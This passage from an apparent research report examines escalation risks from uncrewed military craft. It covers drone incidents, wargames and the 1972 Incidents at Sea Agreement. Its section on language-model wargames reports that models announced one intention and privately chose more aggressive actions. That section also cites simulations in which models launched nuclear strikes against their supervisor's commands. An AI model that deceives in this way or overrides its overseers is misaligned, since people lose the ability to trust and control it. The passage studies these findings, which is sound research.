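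In 2022 the US responded to the same act against the same kind of craft by sending ships and a helicopter, and nobody fired. The more likely explanation for the different response in 2026 is that the two countries were at war by then. Secret technology probably doesn't explain it, because the US military has long maintained that Saildrones use commercially available equipment that isn't sensitive, according to Associated Press' *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (2026).

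### How far the pattern holds

In all the peacetime cases, governments responded to a lost or intruding machine without killing anyone. The two cases that led to lethal force or bombing came after a war had begun. This pattern is fairly consistent, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

Governments often avoid using force after incidents with crewed craft too. In January 2016 Iran detained ten American sailors from two patrol boats and released them the next day. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days, yet neither government used force. If restraint is normal even when crews are involved, a few peaceful outcomes with uncrewed craft are weak evidence of how much the absence of a crew mattered.

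The 2019 case is the best evidence that the absence of a crew made a difference, because Trump gave it as his reason. But the restraint was fragile. The operation was ready, and it stopped because Trump asked about casualties shortly before it was due to start. A strike on an empty radar site might well have gone ahead.

These craft were also not all remotely piloted. Remote operators controlled the RQ-4 and the MQ-9, but the 2016 glider followed a preset route, the Saildrones largely steered themselves, and the drones over Poland were probably flying to coordinates loaded before launch. None of them could fight back. A Saildrone with a machine gun and a rule like boat B's might have killed a dozen of the *Jamaran*'s sailors as they came to pick it up, and the United States would have had to explain their deaths rather than ask for the drone's return.

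### A safety valve or an invitation

Shugart calls uncrewed craft a possible "pressure-release valve". A government under pressure to act can shoot down a drone, which is more forceful than a protest but kills nobody. The drone's owner can let the attack pass more easily because none of its people were killed or captured. In his CNAS study, Shugart calls this option a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a small step that can replace a bigger one. Iran's claim that it chose to shoot down the RQ-4 rather than the P-8 fits this argument well, and the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg has tested a similar idea in wargames.

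The opposing argument is that if a state loses little when its drone is shot down, a rival has less reason to hold fire. Two weeks before Iran shot down the RQ-4, the Houthis had shot down an American MQ-9, with Iranian support according to the United States. A week after that, Iran fired at another MQ-9 and missed. Neither attack led to a known military response, and the next target, the RQ-4, was a much more expensive drone. Tension was rising throughout those weeks, so each attack could have had other causes, but the sequence is what one would expect if restraint encouraged further attacks.

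Rivals also have a reason to harass autonomous craft in particular. Shugart notes that a rival may provoke one to see how it reacts and learn what its software will do. A rival can learn more from such tests when a navy is more secretive about its response rules.

More harassment of uncrewed craft matters because people are usually nearby. A P-8 was flying near the RQ-4, the *Bowditch* was within 500 yards of the Chinese boat, and the two Iranian boats in September 2026 had crews. A missile aimed at a drone could hit a crewed aircraft beside it, or a commander could send a crewed ship to rescue an uncrewed craft and end up fighting over it.

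Both arguments can be right, because one concerns how dangerous each encounter is and the other concerns how many there are. Suppose two rivals have 10 tense encounters a year between crewed craft, and 1 in 100 ends in a deadly clash. On average, that means one deadly clash every 10 years. If they switch to uncrewed craft and only 1 in 500 encounters turns deadly, the average falls to one every 50 years. But if they also start having 100 encounters a year because they worry less about losing a machine, it rises to one every 5 years, twice the original rate.

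These numbers are invented, and nobody has good real ones. In this example, encounters would have to become more than five times as common to cancel out the benefit. The real cases support the safety-valve argument fairly well for single incidents in peacetime. The evidence that using uncrewed craft leads to many more incidents is weaker, mostly because the largest increase came during a war, when attacks on all kinds of craft became more common.

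### Missing cases

Most of the known encounters are ones that at least one government chose to publicise. The same Russian report cites an October 2026 Congressional Research Service count of 81 US aircraft lost or damaged in the Iran war, 47 of them drones. Very few of those 47 cases were reported individually in the news. In peacetime, too, a navy may lose a small drone without knowing whether a rival took it, or it may know and keep quiet.

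This could bias the record in either direction. If governments quietly settle most incidents, restraint is even more common than it appears. But if a drone incident led to a war, people might remember it as the start of the war and leave it off lists of drone incidents.

The cases also come from a few rivalries, with five of the eight in the table between Iran and the United States, so they are a poor guide to the western Pacific, where a government might react very differently. In October 2013, after Japan considered shooting down foreign drones that entered its airspace, China's defence ministry said it would regard such a shootdown as an act of war and strike back. No one has tested that threat, and it may have been a bluff.

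The record contains hardly any peacetime encounters in which one side's autonomous craft met the other's. Outsiders might not recognise one if it happened because, as Shugart points out, an observer can't readily verify whether software or a remote operator is controlling a craft. People also had time to think in nearly every recorded encounter, whereas in the reef case the shooting is over before the duty officers can intervene. The record therefore gives some reason to expect that ministers would stay calm after losing a patrol boat, but little idea of how often two autonomous boats would shoot at each other, which is the most important question here.

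### Drones fighting drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drones have been ramming each other since at least 2022, and both sides now use interceptor drones. This is the largest body of experience with machines fighting machines, and engineers could use it to answer some technical questions, such as how often an interceptor's software locks on to the wrong object, how quickly an engagement ends, and what jamming does to a craft that loses contact with its operator. If armies shared their measurements, a navy could use them to estimate how a boat like boat B would perform among real waves, birds and fishing vessels.

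The war in Ukraine can't show whether machines would start a fight that nobody wanted, because both armies send their drones out to fight. An interceptor that destroys a Russian drone has done what its operator ordered, and Russia was going to launch more drones the next day anyway. Neither side sets its software for peacetime, when the hard problem is telling an aggressive manoeuvre from an attack. A Ukrainian interceptor doesn't have to make that distinction, because an operator has already decided that its target is an enemy.

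## Wargames and simulations

Researchers have used wargames to try to fill the gaps in the record of real encounters. In a wargame, players act for governments or commanders in an invented crisis. In recent years, some players have been language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. A game's designer can change one detail and run the game again, which nobody can do with a real crisis.

### A blockade nobody understood

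*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a game about a future conflict in East Asia. In the scenario, China, the United States and America's allies had all fielded large numbers of autonomous systems. The players chose how much freedom to give their machines and used these settings to show resolve.

An article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the game move by move. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack then cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that supported Chinese decisions, but the carrier was old-fashioned and hardly needed it. China only watched as the United States and Japan next held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences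 set to fully automatic.

China's AI then ordered a blockade of Japan, but sent only one destroyer to one port. The American players could not see the point of it, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarines and ship-based drones to keep Japanese merchant ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank. The allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot the aircraft down. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleet, the fleet withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had gone on.

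Wong and colleagues concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The move-by-move account better supports misunderstanding as the cause, because none of its steps obviously happened too fast for people to follow. China's blockade confused the Americans because a machine had planned it. China may also have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft was low-risk, while the allies found it unacceptable. People on the allied side then decided to sink the submarine. This is still inadvertent escalation, but a slower game with the same misunderstandings might have ended the same way.

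It was also a single game, and other players might have let the cargo ship go. Neither side had such forces in 2020, so everyone was partly guessing how the machines would behave. The RAND team also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding a rival's signals, especially that it wants to de-escalate. That seems plausible for boat B, whose rule about speed and distance doesn't take signals into account.

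### A drone or a crew of four

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have responded more strongly to the second incident because the jet had a crew, or simply because it was the second.

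Erik Lin-Greenberg of MIT ran a more controlled comparison in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He recruited 28 people with military experience and assigned them at random to seven teams, each playing a planning cell at an American regional air headquarters. Every team learned that the fictional state of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over a neighbouring ally, Dakastan. For four teams the plane was an MQ-1 Predator drone. For the other three it was an MC-12, and all four crew members died. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

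All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the teams that lost a drone did. The drone teams proposed measures such as public condemnation, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. They joked about the loss, and one player suggested sending Katunia a bill. One team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel on one of the teams that lost a crew said, "The gloves are off," and two of those three teams decided to send forces into Katunia to bring back the bodies.

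Lin-Greenberg cautions that seven games are too few for statistical inference, but a rough calculation suggests that luck is an unlikely explanation. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have had a 1 in 35 chance of giving the crewed aircraft to exactly those three, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven.

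The wargames show less clearly which feature of the crewed aircraft made the difference. An MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, but the teams that lost the MC-12 talked about its crew and never mentioned money. The deaths clearly mattered. To test whether they were the whole explanation, Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, the officers favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of an uncrewed one, even if the pilot had been rescued.

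Several players on the drone teams worried that ignoring the loss would invite more attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could bring a harsher response, especially from a country with few drones. In another wargame, he found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect no retaliation. Together, his games support both the pressure-release argument and the objection that restraint invites more attacks. In a later book, quoted in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he writes that uses of drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder".

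All his players had military backgrounds, and elected politicians might weigh public opinion more heavily. More importantly, no team played Katunia, so each game stopped after the first American response. Nobody learned whether Katunia would have answered an airstrike with another attack, or backed down after a show of force.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

RAND's game suggests that autonomous systems cause escalation, while Lin-Greenberg's games suggest that drones restrain it. These findings are mostly compatible because the studies varied different things. RAND's players handed decisions to machines to different degrees, which changed who decided and how fast. Lin-Greenberg's players made every decision themselves, and only the type of aircraft they had lost varied.

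According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article, Wong and colleagues thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and most of the forces in the field were machines. They thought it was most likely when machines made the decisions and most of the forces in the field were people.

| | Mostly machines in the field | Mostly people in the field |
|---|---|---|
| People decide | The United States and Japan in RAND's game; Lin-Greenberg's drone teams | Lin-Greenberg's crewed-aircraft teams |
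| Machines decide | The two boats at the reef | China in RAND's game |

Neither study put both sides in the reef's part of the grid. The two games were also very different, so combining their results supports only a guess that machines would make the first clash more likely and that the lack of casualties would make it easier to contain.

The two games still differ in how far players escalated after losing only machines. In RAND's game, the allies sank a crewed submarine, while Lin-Greenberg's drone teams never went nearly that far. The likeliest reason is that his teams had lost one drone, while the allies had lost a ship and aircraft and faced a campaign against Japanese shipping. This fits Lin-Greenberg's own warning about repeated losses, since a government that tolerates losing one patrol boat might not tolerate losing a fourth.

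In the safest combination, the United States and Japan kept people in charge, which made them passive and let China decide when the conflict would escalate. An admiral could read this result as a reason to delegate more to machines, even though RAND thought delegation made escalation more likely.

### Trying out rules in the South China Sea

CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran an exercise to test rules for uncrewed craft in a crisis, as part of the research for Shugart's 2024 report. It was set in the South China Sea in 2030. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, in which the United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions. The United States and China both deploy large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and small submarines, some remotely controlled and others run by AI.

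Shugart had drafted several options, from a declaration by the United States alone to a detailed agreement with China. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, helped him design the exercise and gather experts to play it. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt rules for their own craft even if China rejects the rules, or accepts and then breaks them.

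Shugart thought the United States would give up little by doing this, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. Even if Chinese craft behaved unpredictably, American ones would not add to the confusion. As in the earlier calculation, one side's restraint may or may not be enough. Boat B would not have fired if boat A had followed a published rule against running straight at other vessels, but it still would have fired if the rule had only required boat A to show a light.

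Based on the exercise, however, Shugart wrote in War on the Rocks that such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when uncrewed craft themselves could have a steadying effect. He explains in his CNAS report that one or both sides might set the rules aside to use uncrewed craft for low-stakes moves against each other. If the risk of war is concentrated in severe crises, as the history suggests, rules that fail in those crises would be useful mainly for preventing the incidents that could lead to them.

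This evidence is weaker than Lin-Greenberg's. The person who organised the exercise had also written the rules, and its main result is a judgement that experts reached after playing but might also have reached in a seminar.

### The first games with language models

Schneider also co-wrote an early study of language models as wargame players, led by Juan-Pablo Rivera and published in 2024. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises it. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. Each model made military and foreign policy decisions for a nation, and another model determined the consequences. Some scenarios involved an invasion or a cyberattack.

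All five models showed a statistically significant escalation at the start, though peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Worryingly, most of the models chose violence or even nuclear weapons in rare cases. An average would hide these cases, but a single one could matter more than a hundred peaceful runs if a government were relying on the model.

Max Lamparth, one of Rivera's co-authors, then led *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, set in 2026. The crisis involves an American carrier group and many small vessels from China's maritime militia. An automated weapon also fires by mistake, so this is one of the few games to include something like an unintended engagement.

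The first version of *Human vs. Machine* shows considerable overlap between the people's and the models' answers. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reviewing the study in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), emphasises the differences, describing the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Both descriptions could be accurate, since two groups can agree on most questions and still differ on when to use force.

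One exercise, however, found AI less aggressive than humans. In December 2024 two teams, one led by humans and the other by AI, played the American National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports that the humans consistently raised the stakes and signalled that they were willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. A single exercise can't overturn the other results, but it is evidence against the claim that language models are always more aggressive than people.

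### Payne's nuclear crises

In Payne's own, much more detailed study, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The models moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

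The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels on his scale. Tactical nuclear weapons are smaller ones meant for battlefield use.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or gestures (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat of a strategic strike (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
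| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In roughly 650 choices, no model used any of the eight conciliatory options on the menu. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times. When they de-escalated, they became less violent without making any concessions.

Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's play drastically. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight against other models. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

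Good behaviour early in a game was a poor predictor of later behaviour. At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but at higher stakes most of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements. GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint, so before the final turn of one game Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

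The simulation had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had moved knew it was a mistake. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times through such an accident. It had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other. Only Gemini ever chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

Accidents therefore produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars, but Payne decided how often accidents would happen, so that proportion can't be used to estimate the real-world risk. The accidents were so destructive because GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions. Both happened on the last turn, when the rival no longer had a chance to ask whether the attack was a mistake. Blaming a malfunction works only if the other government believes the explanation, and these cases don't show whether it would.

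### Where the aggression comes from

The models' aggression might come from their training or from the games. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, nuclear policy analysts, blame the training text, which they think contains a lot about coercion and deterrence and relatively little about de-escalation. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect the design of the games (League and Dawson, 2026).

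*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with AI players on both sides. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

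League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: players began without assigned goals, and they could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The researchers say they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only those two features. This would be inexpensive and would settle much of the argument.

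League and Dawson write that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of simulations. In his overview of the results, Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, while tactical use ranged from 64 to 86 percent depending on the model. The two accounts may be compatible, because the share of games in which either side used a tactical weapon would be higher than the average for single models.

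The options offered to a model can restrict the outcome of a simulation. In an example from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Chinese conventional strikes have cut the American nuclear arsenal to half its prewar size. A model advising the United States can choose to use or threaten nuclear force, to use or threaten conventional force, or not to escalate. It chose to threaten nuclear force. It could not propose a ceasefire or call Beijing, so nobody can tell whether it would have chosen either. The benchmark takes some sensible precautions, such as shuffling the order of the options and counting refusals as results.

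The wording of a prompt can determine whether a model answers at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models as advisers to Alpha, a fictional country competing with Beta for a resource called "oranium". When asked directly whether Alpha should launch a nuclear strike, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer. All nine took part when the prompt presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Leaving out the refusals would make these models look more willing to advise a strike than they are.

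In the paper whose title ends "Try Asking It in Japanese", the researchers then changed only the language of the prompt. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) cites earlier work that found models framed international tensions differently in different languages. If a model's advice depends on the language of the question, two allies using the same model could receive conflicting advice in the same crisis.

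The rules for winning matter too. In the game with Alpha and Beta, players choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and choosing level 10 launches them, which eliminates the opponent and ends the game. A model that launches may therefore just be playing to win. Payne's games all ended with a winner, most of them by knockout, so the models had little reason to accept a modest loss. This may help explain why they never made a concession, although Payne himself suggests that their training made them unable to give in, or that they were protecting their reputation.

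Numerical scores can also mislead. The numbers on Payne's scale mainly rank actions, so the rise in GPT-5.2's median peak from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one doesn't mean that it escalated five times as much. If Payne had numbered his 30 actions from 1 to 30, the same games would have produced a very different ratio.

### Models that play governments

The way these language models acted when playing a president can't be used to estimate how often two patrol boats would shoot at each other. None of the models controlled a weapon. In Payne's study they produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, or almost 2,400 words a turn, while Boat B's software just applies a fixed rule.

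The results are more relevant to what could happen after a clash. Defence ministries are already exploring AI for analysis and planning, and an officer might ask a language model what to do about a damaged boat. A model that never suggests a concession could make a small clash worse, particularly if the officer had a deadline and trusted the model too readily. But the model would only be advising, and these studies mostly leave out the person who would read its advice and might ignore it.

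*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes simulations in which models carried out nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. This comes closer than the other results to an attack that no government ordered. But it is a failure of control rather than a clash between two working systems, so it belongs with the incidents in which AI agents broke into outside networks.

Some researchers use language models without claiming that they behave like states. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses them to test how players respond to the structure of a conflict, and says its main aim is not to show that the models mirror human decision-makers. This use is easier to defend because researchers can compare versions of a game without assuming that the models behave like a real cabinet.

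### What a game can establish

A game can show that a path to war is plausible. In RAND's game, each step from the unusual blockade to the missile attack made some sense to the side that took it, so anyone who thinks the sequence absurd has to explain which step real governments would refuse to take. A game is better evidence of this than a thought experiment like Leys's, in which one author decides what every side does.

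A game can also show what changes players' decisions, if its designer varies one thing at a time. Lin-Greenberg's teams responded differently when a crew died than when only a machine was lost. League and Dawson's players seemed to change their behavior when Red received a goal. A navy or a government can use such results to identify decisions worth examining before a crisis.

Wargames can't give the probability of war, which depends on how often crises like the one in the game arise and how often they then lead to war. Designers start their games in the middle of a crisis, so the games provide no evidence of how often crises arise. They may also be a poor guide to how often crises lead to war. Lin-Greenberg warns that players may take more risks than real officials because nothing is at stake, and League and Dawson add that games encourage players to act when real leaders might wait.

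Running a game more times doesn't solve this. If 300 of 1,000 runs with one model ended in war, the model's estimated rate of war in that game would be 30 percent, give or take about three points. That estimate would be precise, but it would describe the model in that game rather than any government. In an extreme case, League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the AI players had France invade Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The players were apparently following the historical record, so a thousand more runs would probably have put the chance of an invasion close to 100 percent.

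A better test of the reef case would have two stages. In the first, separate teams of engineers would write rules for rival patrol boats without seeing each other's work, and the boats would meet thousands of times in simulated waters to show which pairs of rules lead to shooting. In the second, human players acting as the two governments would take over whenever the boats fired on each other, with only the delayed and incomplete information that real ministers would have. This would show what makes the players escalate or stop. The clash rate would still apply only to the rules and waters simulated, and navies have good reasons not to hand over the rules they use.

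## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and why it held

The Cold War offers the best evidence of whether governments that distrust each other would accept rules for their forces and keep to them, which wargames can't show. In 1972, after years of harassing each other, the American and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for their ships and aircraft on and over the high seas. Advocates of rules for uncrewed craft often take the agreement as a model.

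### From collisions to talks

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships deliberately bumped each other, a practice called shouldering, and aircraft made low passes and mock attacks. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the American carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). Soviet warships also collided with the destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan as the destroyer tried to keep them away from a carrier's flight operations. Pedrozo puts that collision two weeks before the bomber crash, but it is usually dated to May 1967.

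The naval historian David Winkler traces these incidents to the Soviet naval build-up that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents Sea*. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov was turning the Soviet navy from a coastal force into an ocean-going one, so it met the U.S. Navy more often. By 1970 he could hold an exercise with more than 200 ships.

The United States offered talks in the spring of 1968, before the bomber crash. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to its own forces, dates the offer to April, while the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) dates it to March. The Soviet government did not accept until November 1970.

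Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that they needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs were discussing practical problems away from political attention. Gorshkov and John Warner, the American navy secretary, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

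### What captains and pilots had to do

The agreement required captains to observe the letter and spirit of the collision regulations, the traffic rules for all vessels. But as the U.S. Navy explains, those regulations don't fully account for a ship that follows another to watch it, and no internationally recognised rules existed for military aircraft approaching ships or each other. The agreement's main provisions, as Pedrozo and FAS summarise them, cover these situations, where the two navies most needed rules.

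| Situation | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Ships close together | Stay well clear, to avoid any risk of collision |
| Watching a rival's ship | Keep a safe distance and do nothing to "embarrass" or endanger it |
| Near a formation, or a ship launching aircraft or refuelling | Do not hinder its manoeuvres |
| Weapons | Do not simulate attacks or launch objects towards passing ships |
| Lights | Do not illuminate the other ship's bridge |
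| Aircraft | Approach with great caution, with no mock attacks, no aerobatics over ships and no dropping of hazardous objects near them |
| Exercises with submerged submarines | Show the agreed warning signals |
| Actions that could endanger shipping or aircraft | Give notice, as a rule three to five days ahead |

The agreement bans simulated attacks, which include aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side. This rule is unusually useful because a crew that sees a gun swing towards it has to guess whether a shot will follow. That guess is much easier if neither side ever aims at the other in peacetime.

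The agreement sets no distance for "well clear", so captains have to judge how far that is. In the reef case, boat A's run at boat B would probably break the "well clear" rule, and country B could call it a simulated attack. Country A could reply that its boat would have turned away at 50 metres.

The two navies also needed a way to state their intentions, so in 1974 they adopted a table of short signals that ships could send by flag, flashing light or radio. Examples given by FAS include "UY2", which means a ship is preparing missile exercises, and "ZL3", which means it has received a signal but not understood it. The second may be more valuable, since a captain who knows his warning was not understood can try again before he concludes that the other ship is ignoring him.

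The rules apply outside territorial waters and cover submarines only on the surface. By 2008 the American list of forbidden acts also included harmful use of lasers and deliberate interference with communications. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, made such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Some of the other agreements added rules, such as a ban on firing signal rockets towards the other side's ships (European Leadership Network, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*, 2016).

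### Complaints from navy to navy

When something went wrong, the navies reported it through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals. The 2008 instruction tells American officers that these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests". A complaint could therefore reach an admiral with the power to stop the practice, without either foreign ministry having to defend its country in public.

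To support a complaint, the U.S. Navy asks its crews for a chronology, a chart of both ships' tracks and video, which it calls by far the most convincing proof. The video should include part of the crew's own ship, to give a sense of distance, and preferably the wake, which shows how a ship has been turning. Crews must also document American actions that the Russians complain about. Detailed reports are due within 15 working days and provide the material for a yearly review.

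The first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that the American leader, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, told his delegation to forget about intelligence, listen as much as they talked and admit that the Russians might be right. He said both navies could see "the foolishness of the games of chicken". When the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel falsely told Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, for reasons he never understood himself, that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. For the rest of the visit, Alekseyev told people how honest Weinel was.

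The meeting produced a protocol, signed on 22 May 1973, in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. Merchant captains didn't have to learn any new signals. The reviews also gave the navies a regular chance to fix gaps in the agreement and a deadline for answering each complaint.

### How far incidents fell

Pedrozo writes that within two years of the agreement, the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40. He takes these figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and doesn't explain who counted the incidents or how they were defined. Both figures are round, which suggests they are estimates.

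Other accounts also describe a decline in incidents. Winkler writes that they "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first decade. In 1985 the American navy secretary John Lehman, quoted by FAS, said that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The same year the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in the title of an early study. Shugart's report for CNAS concludes that the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not eliminate them.

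The number of incidents depends heavily on how an incident is defined. Winkler's 2017 book lists some 250 adversarial encounters, according to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*. Even if all of them had taken place between 1945 and 1972, that would be only about nine a year, far below McVadon's 100. Winkler was presumably listing notable cases, while McVadon's figure may include every close pass that a captain reported.

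Nobody gives the number of times the two navies met, either, so the counts can't be converted into a rate per meeting. The Soviet fleet was growing and spending more time at sea, so meetings probably became more common. If they rose by a quarter (an invented figure) while incidents fell from 100 to 40, the number of incidents would have fallen by 60 percent and the rate per meeting by 68 percent.

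Changes in reporting could also skew the numbers either way. Crews who know that an admiral will raise their complaint have more reason to file one, which would make the true fall larger than the recorded one. But crews may also stop reporting once harassment seems routine. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (March 2022) warned that incidents with Russia were still underreported and that this weakened the American position at the reviews. There is good evidence that incidents fell substantially, but the 60 percent figure is not very reliable.

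A fall in incidents also doesn't show that the risk of war fell. A review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* in an Air University journal says the agreement contributed considerably to keeping the Cold War cold. That is hard to establish, because none of the earlier incidents had started a war either. If there had been 500 incidents before 1972, each with a 0.6 percent chance of starting a war, there would still have been a one in 20 chance that none did. So the agreement may have prevented a war, but the record offers no direct evidence that it did.

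### Breaches

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 strained the agreement. In the spring of 1980, the American landing ship *Harlan County* was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents followed that month. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes what happened next in Washington.

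The head of the American navy considered postponing the yearly review, due in Moscow on 12 May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against it. He warned that the Soviets might claim the Americans had breached the agreement and insist on renegotiating it, and he said the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The delegation went to Moscow but refused the usual lavish outings. This annoyed its hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

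On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007, west of Sakhalin Island. The Soviet Navy then interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel, and the American commander in the Pacific recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out". By his account they stopped, and at the 1984 review they discussed their conduct openly.

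In 1983 Lehman told reporters that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Soviets had also objected to how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers, he said, and the US Navy had changed its procedures.

The best-known clash of the later years took place in the Black Sea on 12 February 1988. The American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. They did so to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships pass through such waters if they don't threaten the coastal state. Two Soviet warships warned them to leave and then deliberately steered into them. The collisions caused little damage, and nobody fired.

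Pedrozo counts the bumping among the agreement's problems, but the agreement probably did not apply, because its rules do not cover the territorial sea. The captains knew the traffic rules, but their governments disagreed about who could sail there, and each used its ships to assert its position. Resolving that dispute required an agreement on innocent passage, which the two governments reached in a joint statement in September 1989.

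By then they had also extended the approach. In 1987 Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, suggested a similar forum for encounters on land and in territorial waters. The result, the United Nations' *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1990), covers accidental entry into the other side's territory, hazardous lasers, interference with command networks and dangerous behaviour in agreed "special caution areas". Military staffs modelled it on the 1972 agreement, which suggests that both armed forces thought the original was worth copying.

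### What remained by 2026

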